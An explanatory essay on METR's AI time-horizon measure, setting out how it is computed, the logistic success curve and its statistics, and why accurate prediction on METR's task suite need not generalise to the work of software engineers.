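# Predicting AI success within a benchmark and generalising to software engineers

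## The two claims a time horizon can make

An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a two-hour time horizon means that the system completes about half of the software tasks that take people two hours. Researchers time people on a set of tasks and have AI systems attempt the same tasks, so the result depends on the people as well as the AI system. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates has since become one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

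The sentence has two readings:

- Claim A: give the AI system further tasks like those in METR's suite, with human times from similar people, and it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours.
- Claim B: the AI system can do half of the work that takes software engineers two hours.

METR's measurement is direct evidence for claim A. An employer or a government would want to know whether claim B is true, but claim B does not follow from claim A. For a given AI system, claim A could be exactly right while claim B is wrong by a large factor.

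### How METR makes the measurement

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) and starts by measuring how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools that the AI systems will get. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time that someone took while checking the task for faults.

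An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Each agent makes several independent attempts at each task, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

For each AI system, METR then fits a success curve, which gives the probability that the system completes a task as a function of how long the task takes people. The curve slopes down because AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The point where it crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, found the same way, is four to six times shorter in the data of Kwa and colleagues.

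A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes people. It does not measure how long the AI system can run unattended. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures. The length must also come from a single connected task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

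The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks, then, a user can't count on GPT-5 eventually succeeding if they keep retrying.

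The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) supplied 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning that take eight hours each. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56. Writing custom code for graphics processors to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

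In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the second version, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. This matters most for the newest AI systems, whose horizons are at the long end of the scale. Even claim A, about tasks of METR's own kind, is imprecise at that length. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

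### External validity and construct validity

A researcher can check claim A using only the benchmark, by hiding some of the tasks, forecasting the AI system's success on them from how long they take humans, and comparing the forecasts with the results. Claim B depends on two further properties, and this check cannot establish either.

A result has external validity if it holds for people, tasks and conditions beyond those in the study. A measure has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it does.

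Suppose a selective boarding school writes its own reading test. The teachers work out the typical score at each age, so a child with a "reading age of ten" reads as well as the school's typical ten-year-old. Within the school, the test ranks pupils in much the same order every term, and teachers can use it to forecast who will cope with next year's books. Then an ordinary school uses the same test and table of ages, and most of its ten-year-olds get a reading age of eight. The ranking may be as good as ever, since better readers still score higher, but the reading ages are wrong for the new school because "ten" meant a typical ten-year-old at the boarding school. That is a failure of external validity. If the passages are full of rowing and Latin phrases, the test also has a problem of construct validity, because it partly measures what a child's family talks about instead of how well the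 child reads.

A time horizon, like a reading age, describes performance relative to a reference group of people. Its hours are how long the people METR timed took on the tasks METR chose.

Construct validity is a concern for AI measurement generally. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure captures something related to AI capability but clearly not identical to it. He also argues that none of them has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Statistical work can help with part of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and recommend that readers consider each horizon alongside plots that help them judge its construct validity. Such plots can reveal problems within the task suite, but they provide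 no information about work the suite leaves out.

### People, tasks and conditions

Generalising the result to software engineers takes three steps, across people, across tasks and across conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The meaning of a two-hour time horizon depends on whose working time was measured. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended universities in the world's top 100. Software engineers at large are a more mixed group. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of how much this could matter. If the human times are systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be 52 minutes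 or more than four and a half hours. The calculation tests how sensitive the horizons are to the human times and does not show that METR's baseliners are unusually slow or fast.

Generalising over tasks raises a different problem, which is whether the suite represents the work engineers do. Most of its tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a clear goal and an automatic check. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and they are not a random sample of what engineers do in a week. When METR changed the suite for Time Horizon 1.1, the horizons of the same models changed. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Some of this is noise, and the new values mostly lie inside the old confidence intervals, but METR thinks it likely that the new tasks come from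 a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also took the revision as a reminder that it is important to define the distribution the suite should represent. The change was small, since METR had swapped some of its own software tasks for others, and engineers' daily work surely differs more than that from the old suite.

The same person can need very different amounts of time for the same task, depending on the working conditions and what she already knows. A baseliner is a contractor who is new to the code and has been told to finish as quickly as possible, and a program scores the result. A salaried engineer may have worked in that code for years, and a colleague will review the change before it is merged.

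Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such context matters, using a small set of real code changes from METR's own projects. Contractors took between five and 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, two hours of a contractor's time correspond to between seven and 24 minutes of a maintainer's. The gap seems better described as a difference in context than as a difference between people, since a contractor who stayed for a year would become a maintainer. The sample is too small and too specific to METR for the ratio to be applied elsewhere. Still, METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context could finish in two hours.

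Scoring also matters, since METR reports that its agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. Pay probably matters too, because somebody on a short contract has less reason than the code's owner to write documentation that a team will want next year, and so may declare the task finished sooner.

Direct evidence for claim B would resemble the internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026. The company estimates that its agents' success on research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These are averages, and success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

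On METR's suite, GPT-5 had a horizon in that same two-to-four-hour band more than a year earlier, whichever version of the suite one uses. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still succeeded slightly less than half the time on the company's own work. The comparison is loose and only partly tests claim B, because OpenAI estimated the human times and the work is AI research at a single company. But the gap is in the direction one would expect from METR's caveats.

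### What hangs on the difference

METR's announcement of the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes human time as "strongly predictive" of whether a model succeeds, but calls it unclear how the rapid rise in capabilities corresponds to real-world impact. Kwa and colleagues make their forecast conditional on claim B. They write that if the results generalise to real-world software tasks, AI systems will within five years be capable of automating many software tasks that take a person a month.

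Popular accounts of the time horizon tend to drop the "if". By February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* was telling its audience that AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months, without mentioning tasks or human time. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* uses the horizon's recent growth to reach a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that many posts sharing the chart suggest or state outright that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. It also quotes the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which called the benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The chart also informs policy. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is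 a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the science of AI capabilities and risks.

Meanwhile, models have been approaching the limit of what the suite can measure. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it had then. An update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

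Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) replied almost immediately to forecasts based on the chart. Naam argues that METR's horizon measures benchmark performance, and that extrapolating from it dramatically overestimates the length of task that AI can manage in real research. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, and thinks the gap is widening. If he is right, claim B fails, as do the forecasts that depend on it. But his argument is narrower than his title, and claim A, which can be tested on METR's own tasks, could still be true.

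## How well human time predicts AI success within the benchmark

To test claim A, a researcher has to turn each task's human time into a probability that the AI system will complete it. METR does this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Its formula for the success curve has two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each AI system:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely and negative when failure is more likely. Each time the human time doubles, its log₂ rises by 1, so the log-odds fall by *b*. For a given *b*, a more capable AI system has a higher *a*. A larger *b* makes the curve steeper, so the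 system goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over a narrower range of task lengths.

### From the success curve to a horizon

At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are zero, so the formula gives

log₂(50% horizon) = *a* / *b*

At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so

log₂(80% horizon) = (*a* − 1.386) / *b*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the 80% horizon is 1.386 / *b* doublings shorter:

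80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.386 / *b*)

Take an AI system with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a *b* of 0.6. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 2^2.31 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The same two numbers fix the rest of the curve:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
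| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found a four-to-sixfold gap between the two horizons, which corresponds to a *b* between about 0.54 and 0.69.

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, even one that nobody could check. In the example, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, with scoring errors on far fewer than 1% of them. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, fewer than a single band would need.

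METR finds *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It fits each AI system separately, typically with eight attempts per task. It groups similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into about 80 families and gives tasks in larger families less weight.

An AI system's results on tasks of every length go into the same two numbers, so better results on short tasks can lower its 50% horizon. Alexander Barry showed this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR (2026). He took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any AI system METR had measured, and changed them so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. No result got worse, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

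This happens because AI systems occasionally fail at very easy tasks. A steep curve would give such failures almost no probability, so the best fit is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Few tasks in the suite are long enough to constrain the far end of Opus 4.6's curve. The same change made little difference to the 50% horizon of weaker AI systems.

### Testing the forecasts

For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their AI systems and compared the average with the logarithm of the task's human time. They report an R² of 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another, so human time accounts for around four fifths of the variation in average success between tasks. The average success rate falls by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time.

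Some of this high figure comes from the wide range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours. We would expect AI systems to do better at picking out a shell script than at a day of research engineering. In the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 (2025) complains that the straight line only looks good for the tasks under a minute. A reader then had an AI model redo the calculation without the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, and got an R² of 0.51. The number deserves some caution because an AI model did the work. The slope hardly changed, so a doubling of human time still mattered about as much as before. But the remaining tasks spanned fewer doublings, so other differences between tasks made up more of the variation. The lower figure is more relevant to predicting whether an AI system will manage a particular two-hour task.

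R² has another weakness as a test of claim A. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line and measured its fit on the same tasks, whereas claim A is about further tasks. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which hides each part of the data in turn and predicts it from the rest. In a note for METR, Barry hides a whole task family at a time, because including one crossword in the fit would make it unfairly easy to predict another.

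Two scores are commonly used to grade the forecasts, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the AI system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure. The two scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. If the forecast is 99.9% and the system fails, the Brier score is just under its maximum of 1, while the log score is 6.9 and has no maximum. Both are "proper" scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects to score best by stating the probability she believes.

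Even an ideal success curve would have a Brier score above zero, because it gives tasks at the 50% horizon a 50% chance of success, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether the AI succeeds or fails.

Barry compared METR's formula with eleven alternatives, including curves with a built-in ceiling on reliability and methods that assume no particular shape. A simpler version of METR's formula, in which every AI system has the same slope *b* and only *a* differs, did best on both scores. Estimating a separate slope for each system added more noise than information. Several other curves did about as well as METR's, which supports the claim that human time predicts success, since the result doesn't depend on one choice of formula. The exact horizon is less certain, because Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods and its 80% horizon by a factor of two,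 and the forecasting scores gave little reason to choose between many of these methods.

With a shared slope, every 80% horizon is the same fraction of the corresponding 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds no information. The best-fitting curve is then the one that predicts the right weighted total of successes. Two AI systems that attempt the same tasks equally often and have the same weighted total therefore get the same horizon, even if one solved mostly short tasks and the other solved a surprising number of long ones.

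*How to game the METR plot* reports a similar result from an experiment that recovered METR's trend using each system's overall accuracy, the task lengths and one fixed slope. It takes this as a sign that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. That seems right for ranking AI systems. But the human times convert accuracy into minutes or hours, and people rely on that unit when they compare an AI system with an engineer.

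### What the confidence intervals cover

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon, to show how far the horizon might have moved if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. To calculate it, METR uses a bootstrap, which starts by drawing task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families come up more than once and others not at all. METR then redraws the tasks within each chosen family and the AI system's attempts within each chosen task, and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

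The bootstrap keeps each task's human time fixed, so the interval doesn't account for errors in METR's time ratings. It also doesn't account for differences between METR's tasks and other people's, because the bootstrap draws only from task families that METR chose. A narrow interval would therefore be evidence only for claim A.

In practice the intervals are wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of five to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

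A few tasks can account for much of this. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry removed the public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which it had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores were legitimate and attributes the drop to how much a few tasks can matter. He considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices he examined.

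Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizon estimates are highly correlated between AI systems, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every system's horizon. Two systems with overlapping intervals may therefore differ more clearly than the overlap suggests. The growth rate in Time Horizon 1.1 fell within the earlier interval, but this is only slightly reassuring. METR explains that the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might have given, while the two versions of the suite share many of their tasks.

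### Where a longer task is not a harder one

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026. Their baseline was Barry's shared-slope formula, which had outperformed METR's usual formula on 11 of their 12 measures.

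They built two models. Model 1 keeps the shared slope and replaces log₂(human time) with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ human time)

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian required only that it never go down as human time goes up, and the data determined the rest of its shape. All 26 AI systems in their data share the same *f*. (Barry had tried splines too, without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate one for each system.)

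Model 2 comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. Examiners can use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, given everyone's answers. Nguyen and Fithian do the same with AI systems and tasks. In their model, a task's difficulty is the value of *f* for its human time, plus an adjustment for its task family and another for the task itself. Two tasks that each take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty, whereas METR's formula measures difficulty by human time alone.

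To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and forecast each group with models fitted to the other four. They used the Brier and log scores, along with two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The score for the 50% horizon penalises failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for failing at a shorter task is four times the penalty for succeeding at a longer one. They calculated all four scores with three weightings of tasks and families, giving 12 measures.

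Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. Much of the improvement comes from AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new 50% horizons are outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide. Most of the differences for individual AI systems are too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for the new models comes from pooling all 26.

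The function *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. One possible reason is that people spend a large part of a short task reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues noticed this in recordings of their baseliners.

Because of the flat stretch, going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold improvements on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon at tasks of any length, but the chart shows the difference as nearly two doublings.

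In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one AI system at one task, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the baseline curve gave the right probability for each task and the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%.

Some unanimous sets are expected because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system. They should be rare near the horizon, where the curve gives a 50% chance of success, since eight tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only once in 128 tries. The surplus of unanimous sets suggests that tasks given a 50% chance are often a mixture of ones the system can do and ones it can't, and that something other than human time determines which are which. Running an AI system eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks, so Model 2 gives repeated attempts less weight.

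Nguyen and Fithian also extracted an ability score for each AI system from Model 2, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than Model 2's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be an excellent record of how able AI systems are at METR's tasks, but less exact about the human times on its vertical axis, even for those tasks.

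All this applies to tasks of up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly straight line should continue for longer tasks, and *f* might become flat or steep again. Anyone using the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November would therefore have to establish the relation between human time and difficulty again.

### Five questions about validity

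Nguyen and Fithian call METR's basic idea "capability anchoring": researchers tie an abstract measure of ability to something outside the test that people already understand. Human time is one such anchor, and a test of robots might need a different one. They propose five questions for judging whether an anchored measure has construct validity. Applied to time horizons, they are roughly these:

1. Are the tasks representative of real tasks, so that an AI system which solves them is capable in the sense we care about?
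2. Is one number for a task's difficulty and one for an AI system's ability enough to describe who solves what, or would a more complicated model fit significantly better?
3. Does human time have an objective meaning, the same for every task, which captures what we want to capture? And has someone measured it well?
4. Does human time predict how difficult tasks are for AI systems, and so whether the systems succeed?
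5. Is the relation between human time and difficulty the same along the whole scale, so that equal steps in the horizon mean equal improvements?

They call the fourth question predictiveness and the fifth comparability. They conclude that human time predicts AI success well across METR's suite as a whole, but poorly for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Because prediction is poor in that range, they answer the comparability question with a qualified no.

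They openly assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes, which is a reasonable way to divide up the work. But their favourable verdict on predictiveness therefore doesn't depend on whether METR's tasks resemble an engineer's, and can't be used as evidence that they do. The same is true of Barry's tests, and of any test that holds out part of the suite. The paper formally defines a success curve as an average over tasks drawn from some distribution, and the suite is supposed to be a sample from it. The calculation doesn't show that this distribution matches the work of software engineers. If METR had chosen its tasks differently, the curve might have been quite different and still have predicted held-out tasks from that suite just as well.

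Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had also found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Whether human time is a good predictor therefore needs to be tested separately for each kind of work.

If human time predicted AI success as well as possible on METR's suite, the AI system would complete 70% of the held-out tasks with a forecast of 70%, and likewise at every other level. METR could write another cybersecurity task by its usual methods, pay people from its usual pool to attempt it, and forecast the AI system's chance of success before testing the system on it. Over many such tasks, the forecasts would match how often the system succeeded.

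A held-out test on METR's suite would check forecasts only for AI systems that METR had already measured and tasks that it had selected and timed in its usual way. Predicting the systems of two years from now also requires a trend, and Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), finds that four reasonable models of the trend fit the existing data equally well but disagree strongly about the future. An engineering manager could take a task from her own backlog, ask the person who maintains the code how long it would take, and read the AI's predicted chance of success off the curve, but the held-out test would not have checked whether that prediction was right for her task.

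## Why good prediction and generalisation do not imply each other

The engineering manager's colleague and backlog differ from METR's baseliners and task suite. Changing the people and the tasks one at a time shows how either difference could make the time horizon wrong for her team without making METR's forecasts for its own tasks any worse.

### The same tasks, timed with other people

Suppose METR discarded its baseliners' times and paid a random sample of software engineers to attempt the same tasks. The AI systems' results stay as they are. Suppose also that the new times follow from the old ones by a simple rule:

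T′ = *c* × T^*k*

T is the baseliners' time for a task in minutes, and T′ is the time for the target population of engineers. Changing *c* scales the engineers' time on every task by the same factor, while changing *k* stretches or compresses the scale. If *k* is above 1, the engineers take longer relative to the baseliners as tasks get longer.

Taking logarithms gives log₂ T′ = log₂ *c* + *k* × log₂ T. Solving this for log₂ T and substituting it into METR's formula for the success curve gives

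log-odds of success = [*a* + (*b*/*k*) × log₂ *c*] − (*b*/*k*) × log₂ T′

This is METR's formula again, with a new *a* (the part in square brackets) and a new *b* (equal to *b*/*k*). Every task gets the same forecast as before, so if the old curve was the best fit to the AI systems' results, the new one is too. But the time horizon is the new *a* divided by the new *b*, and that has changed:

log₂(new horizon) = log₂ *c* + *k* × log₂(old horizon)

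new horizon = *c* × (old horizon)^*k*

The growth rate may also change. Each time the old horizon doubles, its log₂ rises by 1 and the new horizon's log₂ rises by *k*, so the new doubling time is the old one divided by *k*.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| People timed | *c* | *k* | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseliners | 1 | 1 | 120 minutes | 120 days |
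| Engineers who take twice as long on everything | 2 | 1 | 240 minutes | 120 days |
| Engineers who fall further behind on longer tasks | 1 | 1.2 | about 313 minutes | 100 days |

In the last row, a task that takes a baseliner one minute also takes an engineer one minute, but a task that takes a baseliner eight hours takes an engineer 27.5 hours.

No test of fit can distinguish these three cases, so the only way to find *c* and *k* is to time the engineers. The forecasts are identical, so the Brier and log scores are too, with or without cross-validation. The R² between average success and the logarithm of human time is also the same. The more flexible models of Nguyen and Fithian would not reveal the difference either, because their function *f* can absorb any rule that keeps the tasks in the same order.

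Kwa and colleagues found a real case in which *k* seems to have been far from 1. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR converted their shortest category, "under 15 minutes", to 3.9 minutes, but when baseliners tried four of those fixes, the geometric mean of their times was 32.9 minutes. For fixes in the category of one to four hours, the estimate of 120 minutes was close to the measured time of about 132.

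With the annotators' times, horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days. On METR's tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. The two pairs of times imply a *k* of about 2.5, and correcting for it would lengthen the 70-day doubling time to more than 170 days. This is a rough estimate from six tasks, and the benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the difference in timing alone could explain the gap.

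The success curve doesn't show which way a correction for software engineers would go. Kwa and colleagues point out that baseliners have less context than employees, which makes METR's human times too long, but are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which makes the times too short. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer, expects *k* to be below 1. He argues that engineers with the right expertise would save time mostly on the long tasks, so the horizon would grow more slowly when measured in their hours than in the baseliners'. With a *k* of 0.8, again an invented number, a doubling time of 120 days becomes 150.

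How far *k* is likely to be from 1 depends on the range of task lengths. The longest tasks in METR's original suite take people roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. For *k* to be 1.2 over that range, the ratio between engineers' and baseliners' times would have to grow more than sixfold. Thomas Kwa uses this wide range in his note for METR to argue that even timing errors correlated with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much. For anyone interested only in recent AI systems, the relevant range is narrower, so *k* could more easily be far from 1. If the ratio only doubles between one-hour and ten-hour tasks, *k* over that range is 1.3.

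Completion times for real groups of people won't be related by an exact formula. In METR's small test on its own code, contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes on three issues that each took the maintainers five minutes. With scatter like that, a curve refitted to the maintainers' times would give different forecasts, which might be better or worse. The derivation shows only that the forecasts can be identical while the horizons are very different.

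### The same people, given other tasks

Now keep METR's baseliners and change the tasks. At any given human time, the success curve is an average over all the tasks of that length, and tasks of the same length come in different kinds. The average is therefore

success at length *t* = sum over kinds of (share of tasks of length *t* that are of this kind) × (success on this kind at length *t*)

Suppose an AI system completes 60% of tidy two-hour tasks, which have a clear goal and an environment that does not change, and 20% of messy ones. If 75% of the two-hour tasks in the suite are tidy, the system completes 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of them, so its 50% horizon is two hours. If only 25% of an engineer's two-hour tasks are tidy, the system completes 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of them. Its success rate is lower even though the AI system, the people and the time they take are the same.

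To find the horizon for the engineer's work, take the log-odds of 30%, which are about −0.85. With a *b* of 0.6, bringing them up to zero takes 0.85 / 0.6 = 1.41 halvings of the task length, and 120 minutes halved 1.41 times is about 45 minutes. The same calculation for other mixes, all of them invented, gives:

| Share of tasks that are tidy | Success on two-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
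| 100% | 60% | 192 minutes |
| 75% | 50% | 120 minutes |
| 50% | 40% | 75 minutes |
| 25% | 30% | 45 minutes |
| 0% | 20% | 24 minutes |

(The table assumes that the curve for each mix has a slope of 0.6. If tidy and messy tasks each have their own curve with that slope, the combined curve is slightly flatter, and the horizon for work that is 25% tidy is about 39 minutes.)

A held-out test wouldn't catch the problem, because about 75% of the hidden two-hour tasks are also tidy, so the 50% forecast is correct for them. METR could label its tasks as tidy or messy and reweight the results to match the mix in engineers' work. But the correct weights would have to come from a study of how engineers spend their week, and reweighting can't make up for kinds of work that the suite doesn't contain.

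It's hard to tell in advance whether a task suite will make the horizon too long or too short. AI agents do worse on METR's messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, so a suite that is too tidy makes the horizon too long. On the other hand, Kwa notes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. That could make a suite harder for AI systems than ordinary work of the same length.

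The errors from testing different people and different tasks can also cancel. If engineers took 2.7 times as long as baseliners on everything, and only a quarter of their work was tidy, the 45 minutes would become about 120 again. METR's figure would then be right for engineers who differ from its baseliners and whose work differs from its tasks, but only until an AI system improved mainly at messy tasks.

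### Representative work that is hard to predict

If METR could draw tasks at random from the work of every software engineer in the world and time a randomly chosen engineer on each, the horizon would need no correction for the choice of people or tasks. Human time might still predict AI success poorly. A task can take an engineer all day because it involves hundreds of simple edits, which an AI system can make easily. Another can take ten minutes because the engineer remembers why a colleague wrote the code that way, which the AI system has no means of finding out. If enough work were like this, the curve relating AI success to human time would be nearly flat.

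*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work across the American economy, found something similar. It used tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-5 wrote short, concrete examples of each task, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated five answers to the same example, without knowing that AI systems had written them.

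Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. They also estimated how long each example would take a person. The results cover 6,648 O*NET tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings.

Workers gave 60% of the answers a 7 or more. Success rates were only slightly lower on longer tasks. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate. The fitted curve gives a 67% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 61% on a two-hour task and 57% on an eight-hour task, compared with 86%, 50% and 23% on the earlier example curve with a two-hour horizon.

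Knowing a task's length was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a given answer would pass. Mertens and colleagues report a pseudo-R² of 0.005, where 0 means that human time doesn't improve the forecast. A forecaster who gave every answer a 60% chance would have a Brier score of 0.24, and using the human times would lower it only to roughly 0.238.

Averaging can make the same data look far more orderly. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the ratings into ten bands of human time and plotted the average success rate in each, the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.91. With 100 bands, the R² fell to 0.37. Averaging over thousands of ratings removes nearly all the variation unrelated to human time, so the R² for averages can be high even when forecasts of single results are very poor.

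A flat curve also makes the horizon hard to interpret. The pooled curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, although it includes 2023 models whose horizons on METR's tasks are only minutes long. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of success, which raises a 50% success rate by about 2.5 percentage points, would multiply that horizon by 2.3. With a *b* of 0.6, the same improvement would lengthen a horizon by 12%.

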